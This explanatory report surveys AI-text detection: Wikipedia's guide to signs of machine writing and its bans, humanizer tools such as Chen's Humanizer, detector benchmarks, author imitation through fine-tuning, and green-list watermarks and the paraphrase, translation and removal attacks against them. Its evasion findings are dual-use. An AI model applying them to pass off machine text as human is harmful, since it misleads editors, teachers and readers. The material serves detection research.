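A bad reference doesn't prove that a machine wrote the text. Between 2018 and 2023, a fault in Wikipedia's own editing software led people to cite irrelevant medical papers by accident. A list of Disney television films, for example, cited a study of rat livers. ChatGPT sometimes adds its name to the web addresses it supplies, which shows that someone used it to find a source, but that person may have written the text without it. Editors can correct a false reference without settling who wrote the sentence.

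### How editors use the guide, and Wikipedia's rules

An editor who notices several signs can tag the article as suspicious, raise it on a noticeboard or ask the contributor to explain. A contributor who mistyped an address can usually supply the right one, which the guide treats as evidence of ordinary human error.

In August 2025, the English Wikipedia authorized administrators to delete some machine-written articles quickly. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* explains that people could generate bogus articles quickly, so editors needed an equally quick way to delete them. The rule covers only the most objective signs, and promotional prose or a high detector score isn't enough to qualify an article for speedy deletion.

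Wikipedia editors adopted a broader rule on March 20, 2026. It prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). According to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles*, the vote was 40 to 2. The earlier guideline had covered only new articles generated from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

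Contributors may still ask a model to suggest small improvements to their own writing, as long as they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article into English if they know the original language well enough to check the result. Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI-generated articles* adds that some people naturally write like a language model, so reviewers shouldn't act on style alone.

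Other language editions set their own rules. The German Wikipedia's ban also covers discussion pages, and repeat offenders risk a permanent block. It was more controversial and passed by 208 votes to 108 in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*.

### From a list of signs to a humanizer

*How to disguise your AI writing* (Smith, 2025) recommended the guide almost immediately, on August 29, 2025, both to people who wanted to spot machine writing and to people who wanted to disguise their own. It described the guide as just released.

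The tech entrepreneur Siqi Chen released Humanizer, an add-on for Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, 141 days later, on January 17, 2026. Edwards (2026) reports in *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells* that the add-on lists 24 patterns from the guide for the model to avoid. Chen called the list so useful that "you can just tell your LLM to … not do that". Two days after the release, more than 1,600 users had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, though stars measure interest, not whether the tool works. Another AI assistant, Hermes Agent, now installs a version of Humanizer by default.

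Humanizers existed long before the guide. The company behind Undetectable AI has offered one since May 2023. Wikipedia's list saved Chen the work of collecting the signs, but other developers had already built humanizers without it.

In the guide, the editors ask readers not to treat the signs as the faults to fix, because "that could just make detection harder". If someone removes the word "pivotal" from a paragraph with an invented source, the source is still invented, but readers have one less reason to check it.

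### How much the surface signs reveal

*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) measured how well a program can detect machine-written text from surface signs alone. The program counts features much like those in Wikipedia's guide, such as em dashes, curly quotation marks, bold text, words such as "showcase" and "Moreover", and leftover chatbot text. It combines the counts into a suspicion score.

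They compared it with their full detector, SV-Detect, which runs each text through a small language model. Each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers use labelled examples to calculate the direction in which machine texts differ from human ones at each layer. The detector then measures how closely a new text matches those directions and combines the results with a simple formula.

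On MIRAGE, a collection of generated and machine-edited texts, the surface program had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.82, and the full detector had 0.94 to 0.99. On a second collection, DetectRL, the surface program had 0.88 to 0.91, and the full detector had almost 1.

If suspicion scores follow bell curves of equal width and the program may wrongly flag 5% of human texts, then

true positive rate = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645)

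Φ is the same function here as in the comparison of paired and single texts. The surface program would catch 26% to 36% of the machine texts in MIRAGE and 51% to 60% of those in DetectRL. If one text in ten were machine-written, about 37% to 57% of its flags would be correct. The program could help an editor decide what to check first, but its flags would be poor grounds for an accusation.

The gap between the two programs suggests that machine text differs from human text in many ways that aren't on any list of surface signs. Removing every listed sign may therefore still leave a lot of evidence for a good detector, though Vishnyakov and Gaintseva didn't test that directly.

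### What cheap edits achieve

The same paper shows how much an edit's effect depends on the detector. The table gives AUROCs on DetectRL for unedited machine text, paraphrased text and text with small corruptions, which can include capital letters in the middle of words.

| Detector | Unedited | Paraphrased | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability alone | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
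| Binoculars | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Surface features | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SV-Detect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first three detectors measure how probable the words are. Corrupting machine text makes it look so improbable that the simplest of the three does worse than guessing. But the edits also damage the text in ways any reader would notice, such as putting a capital letter inside a word. The surface program counts such capitals, which may be one reason its score hardly falls.

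The comparison favours the last two detectors, because the researchers had trained them on texts with the same kind of edit. When trained only on unedited text, SV-Detect still scored 96.5 out of 100 on paraphrased text and 95.5 on corrupted text, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. RoBERTa-Base, a more conventional trained detector, scored 94.9 and 64.3 in the same test. The machine texts came from old models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so these figures don't measure how well the detectors would do on text from late 2026.

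Jabarian and Imas tested commercial detectors on text from newer models in 2025. They collected 1,992 human-written passages, including news articles, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write counterparts. Then they ran machine texts through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. Pangram very rarely mistook human text for machine text or the reverse, even on passages of 50 words or fewer and on humanized text. It was also the only detector that met their 0.5% cap on false positives without losing accuracy. GPTZero missed about half or more of the humanized texts in most genres. This is consistent with its poor result on the humanized news articles described earlier, all of which the panel of practised readers recognised.

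These results show that a text edited to pass one detector may still be flagged by another. They come from different tools, texts and models, so they don't give a single success rate for humanizers.

### What rewording can cost

Rewording can also remove information. The guide's examples of machine style include an August 2023 edit to a sentence about a Los Angeles gallery. The edit removed the mention of the gallery's purchase in 1958 and replaced "is" with "serves as". The editors also describe a rewrite that added promotional language, although its author claimed to have removed it. These two examples don't show how often rewording harms a text.

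A humanizer may also be designed for a style that doesn't suit the document. According to its description, Chen's tool will "add real voice", which could improve a blog post but would be a fault in an encyclopedia article, where editors want a neutral tone.

### The case for and against publishing the list

The main argument against publishing the signs is that evasion makes them less reliable, which hurts honest writers too. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of machine-written drafts and 5% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 12. If half of the people who submit machine-written drafts use a tool that removes the sign, it appears in only 30% of those drafts, and the ratio falls to 6. If one draft in ten is machine-written, the chance that a draft with the sign is machine-written falls from 57% to 40%. People who naturally write that way are suspected as often as before, but a larger share of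 the suspicions are wrong.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva see a similar risk for their own detector. They expect that public knowledge of it may encourage writers and model makers to make their text harder to recognise.

But Wikipedia relies on volunteers, and almost anyone can become one, so a secret list would reach few of the people who need it and would probably leak. Publishing the list also helps contributors challenge an accusation, because they can see what the editors count as evidence. And untrained readers already look for signs of their own, many of them wrong, as the profile experiments showed.

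Keeping the guide secret might not delay evasion for long. Developers sold humanizers before it existed, and model makers can measure their own models' habits, as OpenAI did with "goblin".

Nine months after Chen released Humanizer, Wikipedia's editors still listed Markdown formatting among the most common signs in new machine-written text. Markdown is easy to remove, so many contributors apparently don't try to hide their use of a model. But editors can only count the text they notice, and they may miss machine text that has been carefully edited.

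The case for publishing the guide seems stronger for Wikipedia. Its editors can treat suspicious style as a reason to check the sources, and checking can still expose an invented source even if the contributor has read the guide. A teacher judging an essay without references has no sources to check, and so loses more when students learn which signs to remove.

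## Imitating a particular author

A language model can imitate a particular person's writing, either from a few writing samples in the prompt or after fine-tuning on that person's books. In the main tests, detectors missed 10 to 18% of the imitations made from samples and nearly all of those made by fine-tuned models.

### Imitation from five samples

Epoch AI, a research organisation, collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, divided equally between bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. All the passages date from before 2022, so ChatGPT can't have written any of them. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same subject from a plain request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced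 297 imitations and 297 plain pieces.

Epoch ran all the texts through three commercial detectors, using the versions available in June 2026.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Plain machine text missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Imitations missed, all genres | 10.1% | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
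| Imitations missed, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return the verdict "Mixed", meaning that a text is partly human and partly machine-written. Epoch counted this as a miss, because a model had written each machine text in full. If "Mixed" counts as a detection instead, the share of missed imitations falls to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero. This would have added no false alarms in this test, because neither detector gave the verdict to a human passage.

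When a model imitates a particular author, the lack of a flag from Pangram is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the text, but a flag is still strong evidence of machine writing. If half of a batch of scientific texts were imitations like Epoch's, Pangram would miss a quarter of the imitations, and 20% of the unflagged texts would be machine-written.

Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 495 human passages, but their true false positive rates could still be about 0.6%. The rates could be even higher because the passages included five from each author and so weren't fully independent. The passages were also old, public texts by well-known writers, which detector companies may have used as examples of human writing.

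Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages, and 16 of them were fiction, about 10% of the fiction passages. If one story in ten were a machine imitation, only about half of the detector's flags on stories would be correct. In the 2025 tests of commercial detectors described earlier, Originality.ai wrongly flagged less than 1% of human texts but missed 10 to 40% of machine ones, depending on the model, according to Chicago Booth. The company may have lowered its threshold since then, but the two tests also used different texts and models, which could explain the difference.

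The detectors did worst on Gemini's imitations of scientists. Pangram missed 16 of 33 and GPTZero missed 12. With so few passages, Pangram's true miss rate for this group could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. The scientists' writing samples must have contributed to the misses, because each detector caught at least 98 of the 99 plain scientific pieces. The strict conventions of scientific papers may also have contributed by leaving less room for a model's own habits.

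The models had probably also read many of these authors during training. Current models can recognise famous writers from their prose alone. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed all 15 stories by writers with more than a million ratings on the book site Goodreads, while Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. So Epoch's results may not apply to a student who asks a model to imitate their own essays. Still, imitating a style the model knows isn't enough to escape detection, since the detectors caught almost all the imitations of fiction writers.

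In a smaller experiment, Ameen, Rafat and Islam (2026), in *Who Can You Hide Behind?*, had Gemini rewrite 991 machine-written answers using writing samples from 55 authors. The median score from QuillBot's detector fell from 100% to 0%. However, they didn't compare this with ordinary rewriting, and the new versions were much longer, so the imitation itself may not have caused the fall.

### Training a model on an author's books

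Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested both methods in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, a writer received 20 samples, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of a real passage, then wrote up to 450 words with the same content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. This produced 150 human excerpts and 150 machine excerpts.

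For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the original passage. Each copy wrote one excerpt, and the researchers checked that it didn't repeat sentences from the books. The median cost was $81 per author.

Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts that models wrote from instructions alone, but 3% of those by the fine-tuned models. GPTZero's figures were 91% and 0%. There were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, so Pangram's 3% is a single text, and its true rate could be as high as about 17%, which is still far below 97%.

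The result for prompted text matches Epoch's later test, in which Pangram detected 99% of the fiction imitations. For literary prose, samples of an author's writing in the prompt seem to help a model very little, while fine-tuning on the author's books helps a great deal.

There are two possible reasons. Fine-tuning may replace the habits of post-training with the author's own, which makes the text more like human writing. Or the detectors may not have learned to recognise this kind of model, in which case better training examples could fix the problem. Pangram has released new versions since the experiment, but Desai and colleagues' figure of 97% for version 4.1 comes from a mix of public text collections, so it doesn't show how well the detector would do on a model trained on one author.

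### What trained writers and general readers preferred

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one written by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In some comparisons, people chose the better-written excerpt. In others, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The table shows how often they chose the machine-written excerpt.

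| Readers | Question | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, which make these preferences look stronger than they were. For trained writers judging the style of fine-tuned text, the ratio is 8.16. This ratio divides the odds that the machine's excerpt wins by the odds that the human one wins, which is the same as squaring the machine's odds. A 74% share of wins means odds of about 2.85 to 1, and 2.85² is about 8.1. The table's shares for prompted models follow from the published ratios in the same way.

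Fine-tuned text won most comparisons of style for 29 of the 30 authors and most comparisons of quality for 28. The amount of training text made little difference, although Haruki Murakami's model learned from 22 books and Tony Tulathimutte's from two. The human writers were also imitating someone else, with content they hadn't chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that readers would prefer a model's prose to Atwood's own.

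Clichés may explain some of the trained writers' dislike of prompted text. To measure them, Chakrabarty and colleagues had a Claude model list possible clichés in each excerpt and counted only those that two team members independently accepted. Trained writers tended to reject excerpts with high Pangram scores, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this link in prompted text and 1.3% in fine-tuned text, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that fine-tuning removes artificial habits rather than just hiding them.

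This analysis is weaker evidence than the preferences themselves. Pangram scored most human excerpts near 0 and most prompted ones near 1, so the link between its scores and the preferences mainly reflects that trained writers preferred the human excerpts. After fine-tuning, nearly every text scored low, which left little variation for clichés to explain. Even for prompted text, more than four fifths of the link must have had causes other than clichés.

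### A limit on every detector

If imitations keep improving, they could eventually defeat even an ideal detector. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) calculates the limit on detection using the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities for any event.

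For example, if 70% of machine texts and 20% of human texts contain a certain phrase, TV is at least 0.5. It is higher if another feature or combination of features separates the texts better. TV ranges from 0, when the two sources produce every possible text equally often, to 1, when no text could come from both.

Being flagged by a detector is also an event, so the difference between its probabilities for machine and human text can't exceed TV:

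true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

AUROC is the average true positive rate across all false positive rates from 0 to 1. Averaging the highest values that this inequality allows, with the true positive rate capped at 1, gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, only a little better than guessing. Schnell gives a related formula for a collection in which half the texts are machine-written. The smallest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, so the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2.

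| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible accuracy | Highest true positive rate with 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 55% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 95% | 91% |

Even an ideal detector may not reach the AUROC in the table. For instance, if its scores follow bell curves of equal width, a TV of 0.5 gives an AUROC of only 0.83.

The formula applies to any two sources, including one novelist and a model trained to imitate that novelist, but it doesn't give the value of TV. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models can come closer to human writing, which would make detection harder over time. Their evidence is weak. In one experiment, small models learned an artificial language with sequences of three tokens. In the other, the researchers compared four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text, after replacing every token with one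 of five labels to make the calculation manageable. The estimated TV shrank as the models grew, but using only five labels removes most of the differences between texts, and GPT-2 had no post-training.

Detector tests offer better evidence, because TV is at least as large as a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on Desai and colleagues' collections imply a TV of about 0.97 or more, so ordinary machine text was still very different from human text in late 2026. Pangram's results imply a TV of roughly 0.9 or more for Epoch's imitations and 0.75 or more for the scientific ones.

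For the models trained on authors' books, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.03. TV could have been much higher, because a detector's failure to distinguish two sources doesn't show that they are the same. The excerpts might have been almost indistinguishable from human writing, or they might have contained plenty of signs that Pangram and GPTZero missed.

### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but argue that it is too pessimistic when a judge has several samples from the same source. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 55% of a machine's posts and 45% of a person's, and the posts don't otherwise differ. TV is 0.1, and a judge who sees one post will be right at most 55% of the time. With 101 posts from the same account, a judge who guesses "machine" if most of them contain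 the phrase, and "person" if not, will be right about 84% of the time. With 501 posts, the judge will be right about 99% of the time.

Unless two sources are identical, the total variation distance (TV) between whole collections of their text approaches 1 as the number of independent samples grows. The number of samples needed to tell the sources apart grows roughly as 1/TV², with TV measured on single samples, so halving TV quadruples the number needed.

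This argument assumes that each sample provides independent evidence, but sentences in one essay share a topic and an author, so each adds less. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their proof to some kinds of dependence, which raises the number of samples needed. Dependence can also limit detection even with unlimited text. If one person in ten writes exactly as the model does, reading more of that person's work won't help, so TV can't rise above 0.9. Schnell similarly points out that human writing has no single, fixed distribution, and that extra text can't hurt an ideal detector but won't necessarily reduce its errors to zero.

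Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the effect of length on news and Wikipedia passages. They estimated that the best possible AUROC rose from 0.58 for a detector using single words to 0.97 for one using six-word sequences. This estimate is probably too high because most six-word sequences appear only once in a small collection, which would make even two sets of human texts look very different by this measure. In another experiment, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If its scores followed bell curves, two independent passages should have raised it only to about 0.81, so something else in the setup may have helped. Several existing detectors also did better on longer text, even after paraphrasing.

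The limit matters most to a teacher with one short essay, while the reply matters most to a website that can examine hundreds of posts from one account. The website must also be right that all the posts come from the same source, since a person may write some and generate others with AI. Epoch's passages were all about 500 words long, so its test can't show whether detectors would miss as many chapter-length imitations.

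### Could people recognise the imitations?

Epoch tested only software, and Chakrabarty and colleagues asked people which excerpt they preferred, not who had written it. People can prefer a text they know came from a machine, as some annotators did with the answers to emotional questions on Zhihu. The trained writers clearly noticed differences between human and prompted excerpts, and they may also have noticed differences in the fine-tuned excerpts and liked them.

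The closest evidence is a New Yorker article, cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. The article is a journalist's report and doesn't provide a measured error rate. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers correctly identified the origin of poems only 46.6% of the time, but the result may not apply to people who know machine writing well.

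The five experts who judged news articles could still recognize humanized text because they used other clues when the vocabulary didn't reveal its source. Fine-tuning on an author's books probably removes more clues from the wording than a list of forbidden phrases does. The excerpts in the fine-tuning experiment also took their events from a real author's passage, so readers couldn't have relied on the habits of plot and theme that *StoryScope* found in machine stories. Epoch's models chose their own subjects, which may have left more clues for a practised reader. A fair test of practised readers would need longer texts that a fine-tuned model had planned as well as written.

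## The green-list watermark and what paraphrase does to it

Detectors rely on differences that training happened to leave between human and machine text, and fine-tuning on an author's books can hide most of them. A watermark is a difference that a model's operator adds on purpose, so it can work even when nothing else distinguishes the text from human writing. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described the most prominent design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. This watermark can have a false positive rate hundreds of times lower than a practised reader's, but paraphrase weakens it and other researchers have forged it.

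### How the green list works

A model's vocabulary typically contains at least 50,000 tokens. Before the model writes each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and previous token always produce the same split, so anyone with the key can reconstruct it.

In the simplest version, the model can't use red tokens at all. This damages the text, because "Obama" will sometimes be on the red list after "Barack". The practical version gives green tokens a bonus, δ, which multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. The bonus mainly matters where several words would do. If green tokens would otherwise have had 25% of the probability, a δ of 2 raises that to 71%, but if "Obama" is red and had a probability of 99%, it keeps at least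 93%.

Readers can't learn to spot green words the way they learned to spot "delve". The lists change with every token, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next.

To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. Someone who doesn't know the lists will use about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that chance count, so z measures how many standard deviations G is above γT. The detector needs the key but doesn't need to run the model.

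Suppose γ = 0.25 and a text has 200 tokens. A person would use about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.12. If the text contains 110 green tokens, then z = 60/6.12 = 9.8, far above the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest.

The false positive rate given for this threshold, 3 in 100,000, comes from approximating the distribution of the count with a bell curve. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, the exact rate is about 6 in 100,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also measured false positive rates above the theoretical ones. Repetition can raise the rate further, because a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time. The detector should therefore count each distinct pair of tokens only once.

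With that precaution, the rate depends on the random lists and hardly at all on how a person writes. A formal writer is at no greater risk than anyone else, which isn't true of most other methods.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark on texts of about 200 tokens generated by OPT-1.3B, a small Meta model. With γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, they detected 99.4% of the watermarked texts and flagged no human ones, but with δ = 1 they detected only 72.9%. A larger bonus makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts word choice more. Most of the missed texts were ones where the model had few likely next words. In one example, the model repeated a sports report word for word, apparently from memory, and z was −1.1.

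If 1% of texts came from the watermarked model, about 99.4% of flags would be correct at these error rates. At the same base rate, 15% of flags were correct for the hypothetical reader in the first section, who flagged 5% of human texts.

### Paraphrase and length

Changing a token can change its own colour and the green list for the next token, but if two adjacent tokens are unchanged, the second keeps its colour. A paraphrase usually keeps some of the original phrases, so the share of green tokens tends to stay a little above chance.

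If paraphrase cuts the 110 green tokens in the example to 65, z falls to 2.4 and the test no longer detects the watermark. A text of 800 tokens with the same share of green tokens would have 260 of them, compared with 200 expected by chance. Its z would be 60/12.25 = 4.9, so the test would detect the watermark.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) give a formula for the length needed in a second paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. If green tokens are more common than chance by a fraction ε, then

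T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

In the example, 32.5% of tokens are green instead of 25%, so ε = 0.3, and the average text reaches a z of 4 after about 530 tokens. If a stronger paraphrase halves ε, the text has to be four times as long to reach the same z, and about half of such texts would still fall below the threshold at that length.

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They trained a paraphrasing model, DIPPER, on pairs of English translations of the same novels. They ran it on 300-token texts by GPT-2 and set each detector to flag 1% of human texts. The table compares the watermark with DetectGPT, a detector based on word probabilities. The last column gives the share of paraphrases that stayed closer to the original's meaning than the average human paraphrase does, as scored by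 a program.

| Paraphrase | Watermark detected | DetectGPT | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70.3% | n/a |
| Light | 97.1% | 28.7% | 99.2% |
| Medium | 85.8% | 15.4% | 98.4% |
| Heavy | 68.9% | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Heavy, with reordering | 57.2% | 4.6% | 94.3% |

Watermark detection withstood paraphrasing far better than DetectGPT did. But the comparison used a 1% false positive rate, which corresponds to a z-score threshold of only about 2.3. A threshold of 4 would have caught fewer of the paraphrased texts.

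Kirchenbauer and colleagues had DIPPER and GPT-3.5 paraphrase text by Meta's Llama model. The AUROC was above 0.999 before paraphrasing. Afterwards it was above 0.85 for 200-token texts and above 0.9 for 600-token ones, even though GPT-3.5 sometimes cut the length by more than half. These results may be no better than Krishna and colleagues' 57.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.9 means catching about 30% of texts at that false positive rate, and catching 57.2% would take an AUROC of about 0.96.

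People can weaken the watermark more than either program did. Fourteen graduate students paraphrased watermarked answers to try to remove it, and the best three won $100 gift certificates. The detector could still find the watermark, but it needed about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That is roughly 600 English words, longer than most product reviews and many homework answers. Because 800 is an average, the most thorough writers may have escaped detection in longer texts.

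Watermarked passages can also sit inside a longer human text. Suppose a 150-token passage, 55% of it green, appears in an otherwise human 600-token document. The whole document has a z of only 4.2, while the passage alone has 8.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore search for the stretch with the highest z. This requires a higher threshold, because checking many stretches makes a high score by luck more likely.

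*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found that paraphrase did much more damage, removing the green-list watermark from every text in which the test had detected it. But the test had detected it in only 30% of the watermarked texts before paraphrasing, compared with 99.4% in the original experiment. The watermark was therefore already weak in most of these texts, so the result is weak evidence about long texts with a strong one. It does show that an investigator can't assume the error rates from one set of conditions will apply in another.

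### Translation and watermarks based on meaning

Translation can weaken the green-list watermark more than paraphrase does because it changes nearly every word. In *Signature vs. Substance* (2025), translating text into another language and back cut the watermark's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Some newer watermarks survive translation better. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a model to add a watermark when prompted to. For the three kinds of watermark tested, translation into French and back lowered the AUROC by at most 0.065. After three rounds of paraphrase, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.87. Even at 0.87, a detector would catch less than a quarter of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate, under the same bell-curve assumption as before.

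Better detectors can also recover more of a weakened watermark. One that combines 20 measurements of the text had an AUROC of 0.954 after one or two paraphrases, according to *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026). Its AUROC was still 0.912 after eight paraphrases, although these had severely damaged the text.

Other researchers put the watermark in the meaning of whole sentences. *SemTrace* (2026) summarises an early design called SemStamp. It represents each sentence as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and uses a key to divide the space into regions. The model keeps generating versions of a sentence until one falls in a permitted region. A paraphrase usually lies close to the original sentence, so it often falls in the same region.

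This makes writing slower. If a quarter of the space is permitted, the model needs four attempts per sentence on average. The detector also has less to count, since a 200-token text might contain only ten sentences. The same z formula gives 5.5 if all ten are in permitted regions, but if paraphrase moves four of them out, z falls to 2.6, which is below a threshold of 4.

Watermarks based on meaning seem to resist paraphrase better than those based on individual tokens. In tests with DIPPER, the design in *PASA* (2026) remained the most detectable at low false positive rates, while token-based designs degraded sharply. How well a watermark survives depends heavily on the kind of paraphrase. Some programs reword one sentence at a time, while others, as *AliMark* (2026) notes, also change the structure of the text. *SemField* (2026) calls rewriting the whole document the true test of a meaning-based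 watermark, because it destroys the original sentence structure.

These designs also need some freedom in what the model writes. SemStamp performs poorly on translations even without paraphrase, according to *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026), since a translator can't choose a different meaning.

Published error rates may not apply outside the test conditions. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) set its thresholds on unwatermarked English text by the same model, and warns that the real false positive rate could differ for paraphrased, German or French text. Most evaluations use only English. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) tested six watermarks in eleven languages and found that differences in detection mostly followed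 language families, so a watermark that works in English may be unreliable for whole groups of other languages.

### Checking a text against stored outputs

To catch paraphrased text, Krishna and colleagues proposed searching a company's stored outputs for a close match, since paraphrase changes the words but keeps most of the content. The search works even if machine text is indistinguishable from human writing, so the limit that total variation distance places on detectors does not apply to it.

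Researchers built two databases of 15 million machine-written texts each and tested whether searching them could detect heavily paraphrased passages. At a 1% false positive rate, the search detected 97.3% of the passages in the style of books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. In a smaller comparison using answers to questions, it detected 97.8% of GPT-2's most heavily paraphrased texts, while the watermark test detected 55.8%.

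A larger database makes accidental matches more likely, so the company has to require a closer match. As the database grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, the detection rate for Wikipedia passages fell from 90.0% to 80.4%. Popular chatbots may answer millions of requests a day, so their databases would soon be much larger. The search also worked poorly on short texts. It found fewer than a quarter of paraphrased passages when given only 20 words, and did best with at least 50.

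Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that storing ChatGPT's output would take only 5 terabytes a month and that one search would take 130 seconds on a laptop. Privacy is a more serious problem. OpenAI would have to keep users' conversations, and outsiders could learn something about those conversations from search results. The method also can't cover models that people download and run themselves, because nobody collects their output.

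A match doesn't prove that the model wrote the text, either. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an essay, the corrected essay enters the database, and the student's own draft will match it.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the stored-output search did as well as the watermark or better on fully paraphrased text. The search did worse than the watermark when a little machine text was pasted into a long human document, because the human passages reduce the document's similarity to any stored text.

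### The argument that no watermark can survive

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that a determined attacker can remove any watermark without a significant loss of quality. Their proof doesn't require the attacker to preserve the meaning, so a student with a watermarked essay only needs some other essay that would get the same grade.

The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good answer to the original request. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable because checking a text is usually no harder than writing it, and the attacker could use the watermarked model itself to do the checking.

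It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes, that a reasonable share of them preserve quality, and that enough changes in a row will produce a text that no longer depends on the original. This last property is called mixing, as in shuffling a deck of cards until its starting order no longer matters.

Finally, the watermark must have a low false positive rate, so that text written without the key is unlikely to carry the watermark. Once the changed text no longer depends on the original, it no longer depends on the key either, so the chance that it passes as unwatermarked is at least 1 minus the false positive rate.

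A watermark would be useless without a low false positive rate, so that assumption is hard to dispute. The other two are less certain, and Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Sandcastles in the Storm*.

To test mixing, the researchers made as many as 1,000 small changes to a text and asked language models which of two originals it had come from. The models answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, after the researchers passed the hardest cases to stronger models, so the changed texts still depended on the originals. But a watermark can disappear long before that dependence does, since an essay may keep its argument after most of its word pairs have changed. The result therefore undermines the proof but doesn't show that watermarks survive.

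Harel-Canada and colleagues tested how well automatic judges assess quality by comparing them with people's opinions of 795 edited texts. The best judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, scored 77.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. An attacker who relied on such a judge would accept many edits that made the text worse. This problem is probably smaller now, because language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, as Zhang and colleagues expected.

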